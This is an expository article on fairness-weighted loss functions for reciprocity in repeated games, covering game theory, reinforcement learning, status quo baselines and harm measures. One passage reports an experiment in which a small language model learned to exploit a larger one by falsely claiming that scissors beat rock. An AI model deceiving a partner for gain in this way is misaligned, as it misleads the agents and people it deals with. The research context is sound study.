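# Fairness-weighted loss functions for reciprocal responses in repeated multi-agent games

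## Repeated games, defection and learning agents

A fairness-weighted loss function specifies how an agent responds when another agent harms it and the two will interact again. It combines a measure of each side's losses, relative to a baseline or status quo, with a fairness function that converts past conduct or the distribution of payoffs into a weight on the other side's losses. If the weight is positive, the agent tries to spare the other side further loss. If it is zero, the agent is indifferent to the other side's losses, and if it is negative, the agent tries to increase them, even if it loses something itself. No single formula is standard, but several families of published models share this form, including economists' models of kindness and of aversion to inequality, and more recent learning programs that keep a record of harm.

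The problem behind these models comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two agents who meet repeatedly can both do well by cooperating, but each can do even better for a while by taking advantage of the other. Researchers call this a social dilemma, a game in which individual incentives lead to an outcome worse for everyone than mutual cooperation. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma.

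### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. In the table the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields a payoff of 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it yields more whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about its own payoff can choose it without guessing the other's action. A pure strategy selects one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. If the other player cooperates with probability q, defecting yields on average 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q more than cooperating. This difference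 is positive for every q, so any mixed strategy that gives cooperation a positive probability has a lower expected payoff than the pure strategy of defecting.

Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It gives each player 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each player an average of 2.5 a round, which is also less than mutual cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists this inequality among the conditions that define the game.

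The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, and its first players played it repeatedly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher, who devised the game, persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for psychologists to understand.

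### Repetition and the discount factor

Repetition changes the calculation because a player can base its next move on what the other has just done. To add up payoffs over many rounds, game theorists use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 3 counts as 3 now, 3γ if it comes next round, and 3γ² if it comes the round after that. γ can be read as patience. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) instead reads it as a model of the chance that the game continues, so at γ = 0.9 each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last. This uncertainty matters because selfish players who knew which round was last would defect in it. They would then have nothing to protect by cooperating in the round before, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

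The simplest strategy that supports cooperation is permanent retaliation, or "grim trigger": cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection defect for ever. Suppose both players follow it. A player who keeps cooperating receives

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

A player who defects now takes 5 and from then on faces a partner who will never cooperate again. The best reply to such a partner is to defect as well, for 1 a round:

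5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Cooperating is worthwhile when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, and so

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, and at γ = 0.5 the later losses add up to exactly 2. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use a version in which defecting on a cooperator pays 4 instead of 5, which lowers the threshold to one third. They also warn that a small difference in conditions can separate total cooperation from total defection. In one model they describe, word of a defection spreads through a social network, and a gradual change in the parameters abruptly shrinks the largest group able to sustain cooperation from all the players to none.

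Tit-for-tat is milder than grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous for its success in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Because it returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does, partners must be more patient to be deterred than under grim trigger. A player who defects once and then resumes cooperating gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the next round (receiving 0 instead of 3), so the defection is profitable if γ is below 2/3.

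There is also something awkward about the retaliation itself. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players fall into exploiting each other by turns. When γ is above 2/3, the player whose turn it is to retaliate would do better to let the defection pass and restore mutual cooperation. This is why, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, a pair of tit-for-tat players is not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which would require each strategy to remain a best reply after every possible history of play. (Generous variants, which forgive some defections at random, cope better with accidents.)

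These two strategies are a tiny sample of what is possible. The folk theorems, a family of results about repeated games, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, provided each player gets more than it could secure if all the others conspired against it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can secure 1 by always defecting. Patient players can therefore sustain averages of 3 each. They can also sustain averages of 2 and about 3.67, with one player always cooperating and the other defecting every third round, because the threat of permanent defection keeps the exploited player cooperating.

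A player in a repeated game still has to decide which of the many equilibria to play, which Conitzer and Oesterheld call the problem of equilibrium selection. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, similarly conclude that equilibrium analysis alone cannot predict where a whole population will end up. The theorems also do not rank the lopsided arrangement below the equal one, so an agent needs a standard from outside them to object to it.

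### Agents that learn

An analyst can calculate a threshold like 0.5, but a learning agent usually starts with no sensible strategy and has to find one by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A neural policy uses a neural network to compute those probabilities, which makes it harder to classify the whole policy as cooperative or defecting.

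The general setting is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each step the game is in some state and each agent picks an action. The state and actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Two boats sharing a fishery play such a game, since today's catch brings in income today and changes the stock available to both tomorrow. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a very small case. If the agents remember only the last round, the state is the pair of actions they just took. There are four possible pairs, plus an empty state at the start, so five probabilities of cooperating describe a policy completely. Tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 at the start and after any round in which the other player cooperated, and with probability 0 otherwise.

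The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards averaged over all sources of randomness. Two common approaches are policy-gradient methods and Q-learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy in small steps in the direction that most increases the expected return. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

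Programmers often express an agent's aim as a training loss for the algorithm to minimise. For a selfish agent, Zhao and colleagues write this loss as the negative of the expected return. A training loss is different from a payoff loss, which is the amount by which a player's payoff in the game falls short of the status quo.

### Where selfish learning leads

Two selfish learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end in mutual defection when each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gave an influential demonstration. In its version of the game, each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for defecting on a cooperator and −3 for cooperating with a defector. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 of permanent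 mutual defection. The discount factor was 0.96, and the threshold for permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation with these payoffs is again 0.5, so the learners were patient enough for cooperative equilibria to exist but did not find them.

Wolfe and Plotkin give the algebra behind this for a slightly simpler dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount b. Let r be the partner's degree of reciprocity, defined as its probability of cooperating after the player cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the player defects. If the player slightly raises its long-run rate of cooperation, the partner's rate changes by r times as much. Each extra unit of cooperation therefore loses the player c and gains it br, so selfish learning favours cooperation only when r is greater than c/b. A tit-for-tat partner has an r close to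 1. Partners with randomly chosen starting policies have an r of about zero on average, and a player facing them improves its payoff by cooperating less. Because both learners are in this position at the same time, they tend never to develop the reciprocity that would have made cooperation worthwhile.

Large language models start out fairly cooperative because of their earlier training, but they lost that cooperation under standard reinforcement learning in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on a prisoner's dilemma disguised by relabelling its actions A and B. All the models began with rewards above the level of greedy play and gradually fell to it. When the researchers added a term that makes each update depend on how the partner is doing,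 a Qwen model's reward averaged 2.96 a round. When they removed only that term, the average was 1.0.

In the same experiments, an agent that erred in the other direction was exploited. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort. The two played a game about dividing coins, in which a hand of rock, paper or scissors decides which player values the coins more. The small model learned to exploit the large one, sometimes by claiming the coins on the false grounds that scissors beat rock.

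Mutual defection is the usual outcome, but there are exceptions, some of which depend on the other agents a learner plays. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners who all played one another. When every agent learned at the same rate, the population converged to unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely, it converged to a generous form of tit-for-tat, because the slow learners were still reciprocating after the fast ones had stopped.

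Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate by varying their partners. The agents played half their games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which they were facing. They therefore had to work out what kind of partner they had during the game and adapt. Adapting also made them open to pressure, and two such agents pushed each other towards cooperation. Agents that trained only against each other ended up in mutual defection, as did agents that knew from the start whom they were playing.

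Other exceptions depend on the payoffs and the learners' settings. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, if its initial estimates are optimistic enough. Pavlov cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after other rounds. Two Pavlov players therefore answer a defection with one round of mutual defection and then resume cooperating. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector gains 2 immediately, and the round of mutual defection then lowers its payoff by 2, discounted by γ. The proof requires γ to exceed (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, but a discount factor cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee does not apply to this version of the game. In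 one study that Zheng and colleagues review, where the temptation to defect was smaller, two Q-learners cooperated when they gave weight to past experience and to future reward, and defected when they neglected either.

All these exceptions keep the agents selfish but change the mix of partners, the spread of learning rates, the starting estimates or the payoffs. Foerster and colleagues' method also keeps the agents selfish, but each agent takes into account how its own policy will alter its partner's next learning step. Pairs of these agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, with an average payoff of −1.06 per round.

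Someone who builds a single agent and cannot control which agents it meets or how they learn can still choose what it values. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) partly takes this approach. Its agent estimates how well its partner is doing by putting itself in the partner's place. It learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own expected return and another that subtracts it, and it switches between them according to how the partner behaves. One such agent can get standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise end up defecting. Whether the agent adds or subtracts the estimate determines whether it treats the partner's losses as bad or good. This raises the question of what designers should build an agent to want after a partner defects, which neither the folk theorems nor selfish learning can settle.

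## Measuring loss against a status quo

An agent that responds to harm needs a way to measure it. The simplest measure is payoff loss, which is a player's payoff under the status quo minus the payoff it receives. If player i's status quo payoff is bᵢ and it receives xᵢ, then

Lᵢ = bᵢ − xᵢ.

If a player's status quo payoff is 3 and it receives 0, its payoff loss is 3. If it receives 5 instead, its payoff loss is −2, a gain of 2.

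A designer can build payoff losses into an agent's training loss, for example by having agent i minimise the average of

Lᵢ + wLⱼ,

where w is the weight on the partner's payoff loss. Written out, this is (bᵢ + wbⱼ) − (xᵢ + wxⱼ). If w and both status quo payoffs are fixed numbers, the first bracket is a constant that no action can change, so an agent trained with a status quo of 3 behaves exactly like one trained with a status quo of 1. The choice of status quo starts to matter when w depends on earlier losses. An agent that turns hostile after a loss has to know whether it has lost anything.

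### Four baselines for one game

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, at least four baselines have some claim to be the status quo.

Mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Mutual defection gives each 1, which is also the most a player can guarantee itself alone. In other games, mutual defection can give a player less than it could guarantee itself. In chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and mutual defection is a crash that either can avoid by swerving. An equitable baseline could be half of the two players' total payoff in the round, which is 2.5 each when one exploits the other. The highest equal payoff would also be equitable, but here it is the same 3 that mutual cooperation gives.

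The last candidate is the payoff a player would have expected if the partner had behaved as usual. If the partner usually cooperates 80% of the time, this is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 for a player who cooperates and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 for one who defects. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) uses a baseline of this kind for the Reciprocator, a learning agent designed to repay help and harm.

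The table gives one player's payoff loss in each outcome. Negative numbers are gains.

| Baseline | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, partner defects | Player defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation** | 0 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| **Mutual defection** | −2 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| **Equal share of the round's total** | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| **Partner's usual behaviour (80% cooperation)** | −0.6 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 3.2 |

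The exploited cooperator has a loss of between 1 and 3 under all four baselines, but the results for mutual defection differ. If the baseline is mutual cooperation, each player loses 2 in every round of mutual defection, and the punishment can sustain itself if both hold those losses against each other. Neither player has a loss when the baseline is mutual defection. This removes the reason for further punishment, but it also leaves both players without a complaint about a situation that is bad for them.

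The loss of 3.2 in the bottom row is odder. The player defected and would probably have earned 5 from its usually cooperative partner, so most of its "loss" comes from a failed attempt at exploitation. This baseline measures surprise. If the partner keeps to its habits, a cooperating player's losses average 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 2.4 = 0, and so do a defecting player's. This measure can help an agent judge what its partner has just done, but it would be useless as the agent's own objective.

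Changing only the baseline can turn an extortionate strategy into a generous one. Press and Dyson discovered a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, called zero-determinant strategies, that force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs whatever the other player does. *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (2022) writes the relationship as

s_X − O = χ(s_Y − O),

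where s_X is the average payoff of the player using the strategy, s_Y is the partner's, O is a baseline payoff and χ is a fixed multiple. In terms of payoff losses, the player's loss is always χ times the partner's. Let χ be 2. With mutual defection as the baseline, the player gains twice as much above 1 as its partner does, so when the partner averages 2 the player averages 3. With mutual cooperation as the baseline, the player falls twice as far below 3, so when the partner averages 2.5 the player averages only 2. According to *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), natural selection in a population of players favours replacing the extortionate strategies with generous ones, and the generous ones resist replacement in turn.

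### Harming and failing to benefit

A partner who defects against a defector withholds 4 points that it could have given. Whether this is a harm depends on how we distinguish harming someone from merely failing to benefit them, which is an old philosophical problem.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of utility. An event harms someone if it leaves that person below the default and if the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs but had no reason to expect them, so the default is having no clubs and Batman has done no harm. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a set at the start of every season, the default is plausibly to receive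 one, and the same decision harms him. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where tips are expected, but not in a country where they are not.

The definition also applies to mutual defection. Had the partner cooperated, the player would have received 5 instead of 1, so the partner's defection caused a worse outcome. If the default is 3, the partner has harmed the player, because 1 is below the default, but if the default is 1, the partner has only failed to benefit the player. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They accept that reasonable people will disagree about it, and regard this as a merit of the definition because it shows what people disagree about when they dispute whether harm occurred.

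Loss can also be measured against a default action instead of a default utility. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken the default action. If the partner's default action is to cooperate, the partner's defection lowers a cooperator's payoff by 3 and a defector's by 4. This method isolates the partner's contribution from everything else that affected the player's payoff. In one of their cases, Alice robs Bob of an amount K, yet the overall effect on Bob's utility is zero. The direct harm is K if the default action is to take nothing, but there is no harm relative to the natural default utility, because Bob has not fallen below it. Beckers and colleagues object that on this approach the default action can never be harmful. For example, if following the clinical guidelines is the default action,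 a doctor who follows them would count as doing no harm even if the patient then had a rare and terrible reaction to the drug.

Experiments suggest that people respond more strongly to an active harm than to a withheld benefit, even when the final payoffs are identical. Cox, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Status quo effects in fairness games*, had 416 students play one of two games. In one, the first player started with $15 and the second with $5, and the first player could give away $5 or do nothing. In the other, both started with $10, and the first player could take $5 or do nothing. Either game could lead to a 15–5 split, and the second player could then pay $2 to reduce the first player's money by $6. After the first player took $5, 40% of second players did so, compared with 24% after the first player failed to give. Second players also rewarded giving more often than not taking.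 At an equal split, they could pay $1 to increase the first player's money by $2, and 37.5% did so when the first player had given $5, compared with 13% when the first player had refrained from taking it.

Payoff loss captures the difference if the baseline is each player's starting money, because the second player has lost $5 after a taking and nothing after a failure to give. But about a quarter of the players who had lost nothing by this measure still paid to punish, so some of them probably used another baseline, such as an equal split. The evidence on punishment is also weaker than the evidence on reward, because the difference in punishment was statistically significant only when Cox and colleagues pooled the data from all three versions of their experiment. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (Keysar et al., 2008) reports a similar asymmetry from five experiments. People repaid giving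 with similar generosity but responded to taking more selfishly, even when the outcomes were the same.

### When an act is a defection

A payoff loss shows that a player is worse off than the status quo, but not that its partner took advantage of it. The partner may have blundered and lost out too. Turner (2020), in *What counts as defection?*, formalises the common idea that a defector gains at the group's expense. The definition starts from a strategy profile s, which lists a strategy for every player, and gives each player j a weight αⱼ that is zero or more. Let Pⱼ be player j's payoff and s₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except player i. An action a by player i is a defection against s if it meets two conditions:

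- Personal gain: Pᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > Pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).
- Social loss: Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

If the payoffs under s are the status quo, the actor's payoff loss must be negative and the weighted sum of everyone's payoff losses must be positive. Defecting from mutual cooperation meets both conditions under equal weights, because the actor's payoff rises from 3 to 5 while the total falls from 6 to 5.

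No action counts as a defection when the status quo is a Nash equilibrium, because a defection must benefit the player who makes it and no player can gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium. So if the status quo in a single round is mutual defection, no action counts as one. The same reasoning applies to whole strategies in the repeated game. If the status quo is the lopsided equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every third round, the favoured player's regular defections are part of the status quo and do not count against that player.

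Even self-defence can count as defection if the status quo profile is badly chosen. Suppose the status quo is that player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects. If player 1 stops cooperating, its payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the total falls from 5 to 2, so player 1 is the defector. Turner acknowledges that the choice of profile remains a free parameter. In a well-known set of experiments, agents harvest apples and zap one another with beams. A researcher who wanted to classify these agents would first have to pick a profile without zapping and measure departures from it.

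Whether a move counts as a defection also depends on the weights. When player 1 switches from mutual cooperation to exploiting player 2, the social loss condition is 5α₁ < 3α₁ + 3α₂, or α₁ < 1.5α₂. If player 1's weight is more than 1.5 times player 2's, exploiting player 2 no longer counts as a defection. Turner suggests that the weights could represent a perceived social agreement or the result of bargaining.

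In Markov games, defection may involve a whole course of behaviour, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) sorts policies rather than single actions into a cooperative set and a defecting set. The unweighted sum of rewards must be higher when an agent uses a cooperative policy, and each agent must sometimes do better for itself by defecting. All agents must also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

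A learning agent usually has to recognise defection without being told which policies belong in which set. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, face this problem with pricing algorithms that keep prices high by retaliating against any rival that undercuts them. They propose three tests:

- An action is a defection if it departs from the agreed path of play. This is the most direct test, but the path may not be observable while the agents are still learning.
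- An action is a defection if even its best possible payoff is no higher than the actor's payoff in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Finding that equilibrium can be computationally very hard. In the prisoner's dilemma the test would catch nothing, since cooperating can yield 3 and defecting 5, and both exceed 1.
- A player has defected if its advantage over the others is unusually large compared with its past advantages. This needs only observed rewards, but it compares one player's rewards directly with another's.

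Their setting also shows that "the group" needs a boundary. Undercutting is a defection against the other sellers, but it benefits the customers, who have no weight in the sum because they are not players in the game.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) takes a more self-centred approach, training a network to predict which of a partner's actions would most harm the agent's own reward. The network assigns a probability to each of the partner's possible actions, and the agent treats an action as a defection if its probability exceeds an even share, which is one half when there are two actions. An action can count as a defection even if the partner gains nothing from it. Unless the network rates all the actions equally, at least one of them always counts as a defection, however mild the harm.

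### König's net loss

Two people can receive the same bad offer and react differently because of what else the other side could have offered. König (2013), in *Net-Loss Reciprocation and the Context Dependency of Economic Choices*, built a measure of loss to explain this. Its baseline is the set of outcomes that the partner's alternative choices would have made possible. (König uses the term "status quo" for the partner's actual choice, the reverse of the usage here.)

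The calculation begins with the best payoff that the player can still obtain, given what the partner has done. If an alternative choice by the partner would have opened up an outcome with a higher payoff, the difference is a material loss. If that forgone outcome is also fairer than anything still available, the player feels entitled to it and has a fairness loss as well. König scores the fairness of an outcome as

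F = a × (average payoff) + (1 − a) × (lower of the two payoffs),

with a between 0 and 1, and the fairness loss is the gap between the forgone outcome's score and the best score still available. The player's loss is m × (material loss) + (1 − m) × (fairness loss), taken for whichever forgone outcome makes it largest. The gain is the mirror image: whatever the player can now earn beyond the best that an alternative would have allowed, plus a fairness component if the outcome that yields it is less fair than what the alternative offered. Finally,

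net loss = loss − g × gain,

where g is between 0 and 1, so gains may count for less than losses. The larger a player's net loss, the more it will pay to impose a net loss on its partner. Unlike many models in the tradition of the economist Matthew Rabin's kindness function, this one does not need to know what each player thinks the other believes.

König's most striking evidence comes from an experiment by Falk and colleagues. A proposer could offer to keep 8 and give the responder 2, or make one alternative offer, which varied between treatments. If the responder rejected an offer, both got nothing. The table shows responses to the same 8–2 offer. The net losses use m = 0.2 and a = 0.375, values consistent with König's preferred version of the model.

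| Alternative offer | Responder's material loss | Fairness loss | Net loss | Responders rejecting 8–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 3 | 1.875 | 2.1 | 44% |
| 8 for the responder, 2 for the proposer | 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 27% |
| None (8–2 again) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| 0 for the responder, 10 for the proposer | 0 (a gain of 2) | 0 | −0.4g | 9% |

Responders were angrier about missing an equal split, which they could feel they were owed, than about missing an offer as lopsided as the one they received. If only material loss mattered, they would have rejected most often in the second row, where they missed out on 6.

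Other experiments show similar context effects. In one, workers' effort averaged 17.5 when an employer had chosen to impose a minimum of 10, but 28.7 when the same minimum was part of the game. In another, 65% of players chose an equal split after the other player had trusted them with the decision, compared with 33% when that player had no part in it.

The model is less successful with gains. In a third set of experiments, first movers gave up either 4 or 16 to trust a second mover with 20, and the second movers shared about as much in both cases. König's model can explain this, but it can't explain why they also shared about as much when nobody had trusted them, unless gains or material payoffs have no weight. Setting g to zero fixes that problem, but then the model no longer explains the trust experiment. König also used these experiments to narrow down the parameters, so the model's fit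 to the data is not an independent test. All the experiments concern a single exchange in which the second player knows exactly what the first one did.

In the running example, with the parameters in the table, a cooperator whose partner defects has a net loss of 2. The player received 0 but could have had 1 by defecting too, so König's calculation starts from 1. It compares this with the 3 from mutual cooperation, which is both a higher payoff and a fairer outcome. The player lost the remaining point by choosing to cooperate, and the calculation does not attribute that loss to the partner.

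### Manipulation and comparability

A partner can manipulate a baseline that depends on its own behaviour. If it cuts its usual rate of cooperation from 80% to 20%, a cooperator's expected payoff falls from 2.4 to 0.6, and each further defection registers as a loss of only 0.6. If it always defects, the cooperator's baseline falls to 0, so further defections register as no loss and a single act of cooperation registers as a gain of 3. Because an opponent could easily shift a baseline that followed its latest behaviour, Zhou and colleagues estimate theirs from several past episodes, which slows the manipulation but doesn't prevent it.

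Baselines that follow a player's own past payoffs have a similar weakness. *Gradual Development and Rough Transition of Cooperation with Reference Dependence* (Onoda, 2023) defines each player's reference point as a weighted average of their previous reference point and their latest payoff. If the old reference point has a weight of 0.8 and starts at 3, and the players fall into permanent mutual defection with a payoff of 1 each per round, the loss is 2 in the first round, 1.6 in the second and about 0.2 by the eleventh, although nothing has improved. Slower adjustment has a drawback too. Onoda shows that when outside conditions worsen and the old level of cooperation becomes unsustainable, players who are used to high payoffs feel even continued cooperation as a loss and are more tempted to defect. Their cooperation has to drop below the new sustainable level before it can recover.

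The mutual cooperation baseline comes from the payoffs of the game, so a partner cannot lower it by behaving badly, but can still dispute what counts as cooperation. A player who benefits from defecting every third round may present this as the established custom, and if the other accepts it, the other's baseline drops from 3 to 2. The payoff that a player can guarantee alone cannot be lowered during the game, but it can be lowered beforehand. If an agent first reduces its partner's fallback from 1 to 0, a partner who cooperates and receives 0 has lost nothing by this measure. Bargaining solutions that start from what each side gets if talks fail are open to the same tactic. An equal-share baseline gives players a reason to hide income. An exploiter who has received 5 but reports 1 reduces its victim's fair share from 2.5 to 0.5.

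The equal-share baseline also depends most heavily on comparing payoffs between players. Suppose we double all of the partner's payoffs and leave the player's unchanged. Neither player's incentives change, since each still ranks its options as before. But mutual cooperation now gives the player 3 and the partner 6, so an equal share is 4.5 and the player has a loss of 1.5, where previously it had none.

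For the other three baselines, a player's loss depends only on its own payoffs. Subtracting the baseline also removes any arbitrary starting point. Adding 100 to all of a player's payoffs raises its baseline by 100, so its losses stay the same. The losses still depend on the unit of measurement, which matters when an agent compares its own loss with its partner's. Turner's sum, König's fairness score and the weight w all require a common unit.

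A designer could remove the units by dividing each player's loss or gain by the difference between that player's payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is 2 in the running example. The exploited cooperator's loss becomes 1.5 and the defector's gain becomes 1, whatever units each side started with. But this treats the difference as equally important to both players, which is a poor assumption if one player's livelihood depends on it and the other would barely notice it.

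## Fairness functions: how a weight turns loss into punishment or forgiveness

An agent that can measure both sides' losses in a common unit still has to decide how much its partner's loss counts. In the published models, the agent minimises Lᵢ + wLⱼ, where Lᵢ is its own loss, Lⱼ is its partner's loss, and a fairness function sets the weight w. An agent with w = 0.5 will accept a loss of up to 1 to spare its partner a loss of 2, and one with w = −0.5 will accept the same loss to inflict a loss of 2.

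### How large the weight has to be

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with mutual cooperation as the status quo, Lᵢ + wLⱼ takes these values:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0 | 3 − 2w |
| **Agent defects** | −2 + 3w | 2 + 2w |

If the partner cooperates, the agent should cooperate when 0 ≤ −2 + 3w, which means w ≥ 2/3. If the partner defects, the agent should cooperate when 3 − 2w ≤ 2 + 2w, which means w ≥ 1/4.

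The second threshold is lower because yielding to a defector reduces the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator reduces the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by only 3. An agent with a constant weight of 0.5 therefore exploits cooperators and yields to defectors, which is the reverse of reciprocity.

If the agent has to guess, and expects its partner to cooperate with probability q, it should cooperate when

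w ≥ (1 + q)/(4 − q).

This threshold rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as q goes from 0 to 1. Outside that range the agent's expectations make no difference: with a weight above 2/3 it always cooperates, and with a weight below 1/4 it always defects. A fairness function that sets w above 2/3 after the partner cooperates and below 1/4 after the partner defects produces tit-for-tat. (All this assumes an agent that looks no further than the current round. A patient agent may also cooperate for the sake of its own future payoffs.)

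Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, used the same reasoning to argue against models of simple altruism. In Rabin's version of the dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 to help the other player by 4, and cooperating with a defector means giving up 1 to help by 5. A player who puts a constant weight on the other player's payoff and cooperates with a cooperator will therefore also cooperate with a defector. Yet people sometimes both cooperate, and sometimes both defect when each expects the other to defect. A model can explain both patterns in the same people only if the weight varies with the other player's behaviour.

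In this game, an agent with a weight of 0.1 already defects against a defector, so retaliation does not require hostility, meaning a negative weight. A negative weight matters when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, second players could pay $2 to reduce the first player's payoff by $6, which is worthwhile only if their weight w is below −1/3.

### Where the status quo enters

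With a constant weight, the status quo doesn't affect the agent's choice, because changing the baseline from 3 to 1 lowers every entry in the table by 2 + 2w. The status quo does matter if the agent treats losses and gains differently. Consider an agent with a weight of 0.7 that counts its partner's losses but ignores its partner's gains. With a baseline of 3, it needs a weight of 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator and 1/2 to cooperate with a defector, so it cooperates with both. With a baseline of 1, it always defects, because it would need a weight of 2 to cooperate with a cooperator, and no weight would make it cooperate with a defector, whose payoff can't fall below 1. A cap on punishment also makes the status quo matter. If an agent stops seeking its partner's loss once that loss reaches 2, it stops when the partner has received 1 under a baseline of 3, but not under a baseline of 1,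 where the partner has lost nothing.

The status quo can also enter through the weight itself. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, set out a general family of models in which a player maximises its own payoff plus a coefficient times each other player's payoff. This is the common form with the signs reversed. Levine then sorted earlier proposals by how they set the coefficient. The economist John Ledyard made it proportional to the gap between the other player's payoff and a "fair amount", which Ledyard left undefined. In Rabin's model it is proportional to the player's own payoff minus a fair amount. If the fair amount serves as the status quo, that difference is the player's payoff loss with the sign changed, so

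w = −kLᵢ,

where k is a positive number that measures how strongly the player reciprocates.

In the running example, how well this rule works when applied to the last round's loss depends on the status quo baseline. With a baseline of 1, an agent whose partner has just cooperated has gained 2 or 4, so its weight is 2k or 4k. An agent whose partner has just defected has lost 1 or broken even, so its weight is −k or 0. If k is at least 1/3, the agent plays tit-for-tat. With a baseline of 3, however, mutual cooperation no longer counts as a gain, so the agent's loss and weight are both 0 and it defects in the next round.

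A designer can fix this by adding a constant to the weight, which has the same effect as lowering the baseline. But a weight that changes gradually can get stuck between the two thresholds. Take w = 0.7 − 0.2Lᵢ with a baseline of 3. After mutual cooperation the weight is 0.7 and the agent cooperates. After its partner exploits it, the weight is 0.1 and it defects. If the next round ends in mutual defection, its loss is 2 and its weight rises to 0.3. This rise is too small to produce forgiveness, because at 0.3 the agent cooperates only if it expects its partner to defect again, and defects if it expects its partner to cooperate.

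### Rabin's kindness function

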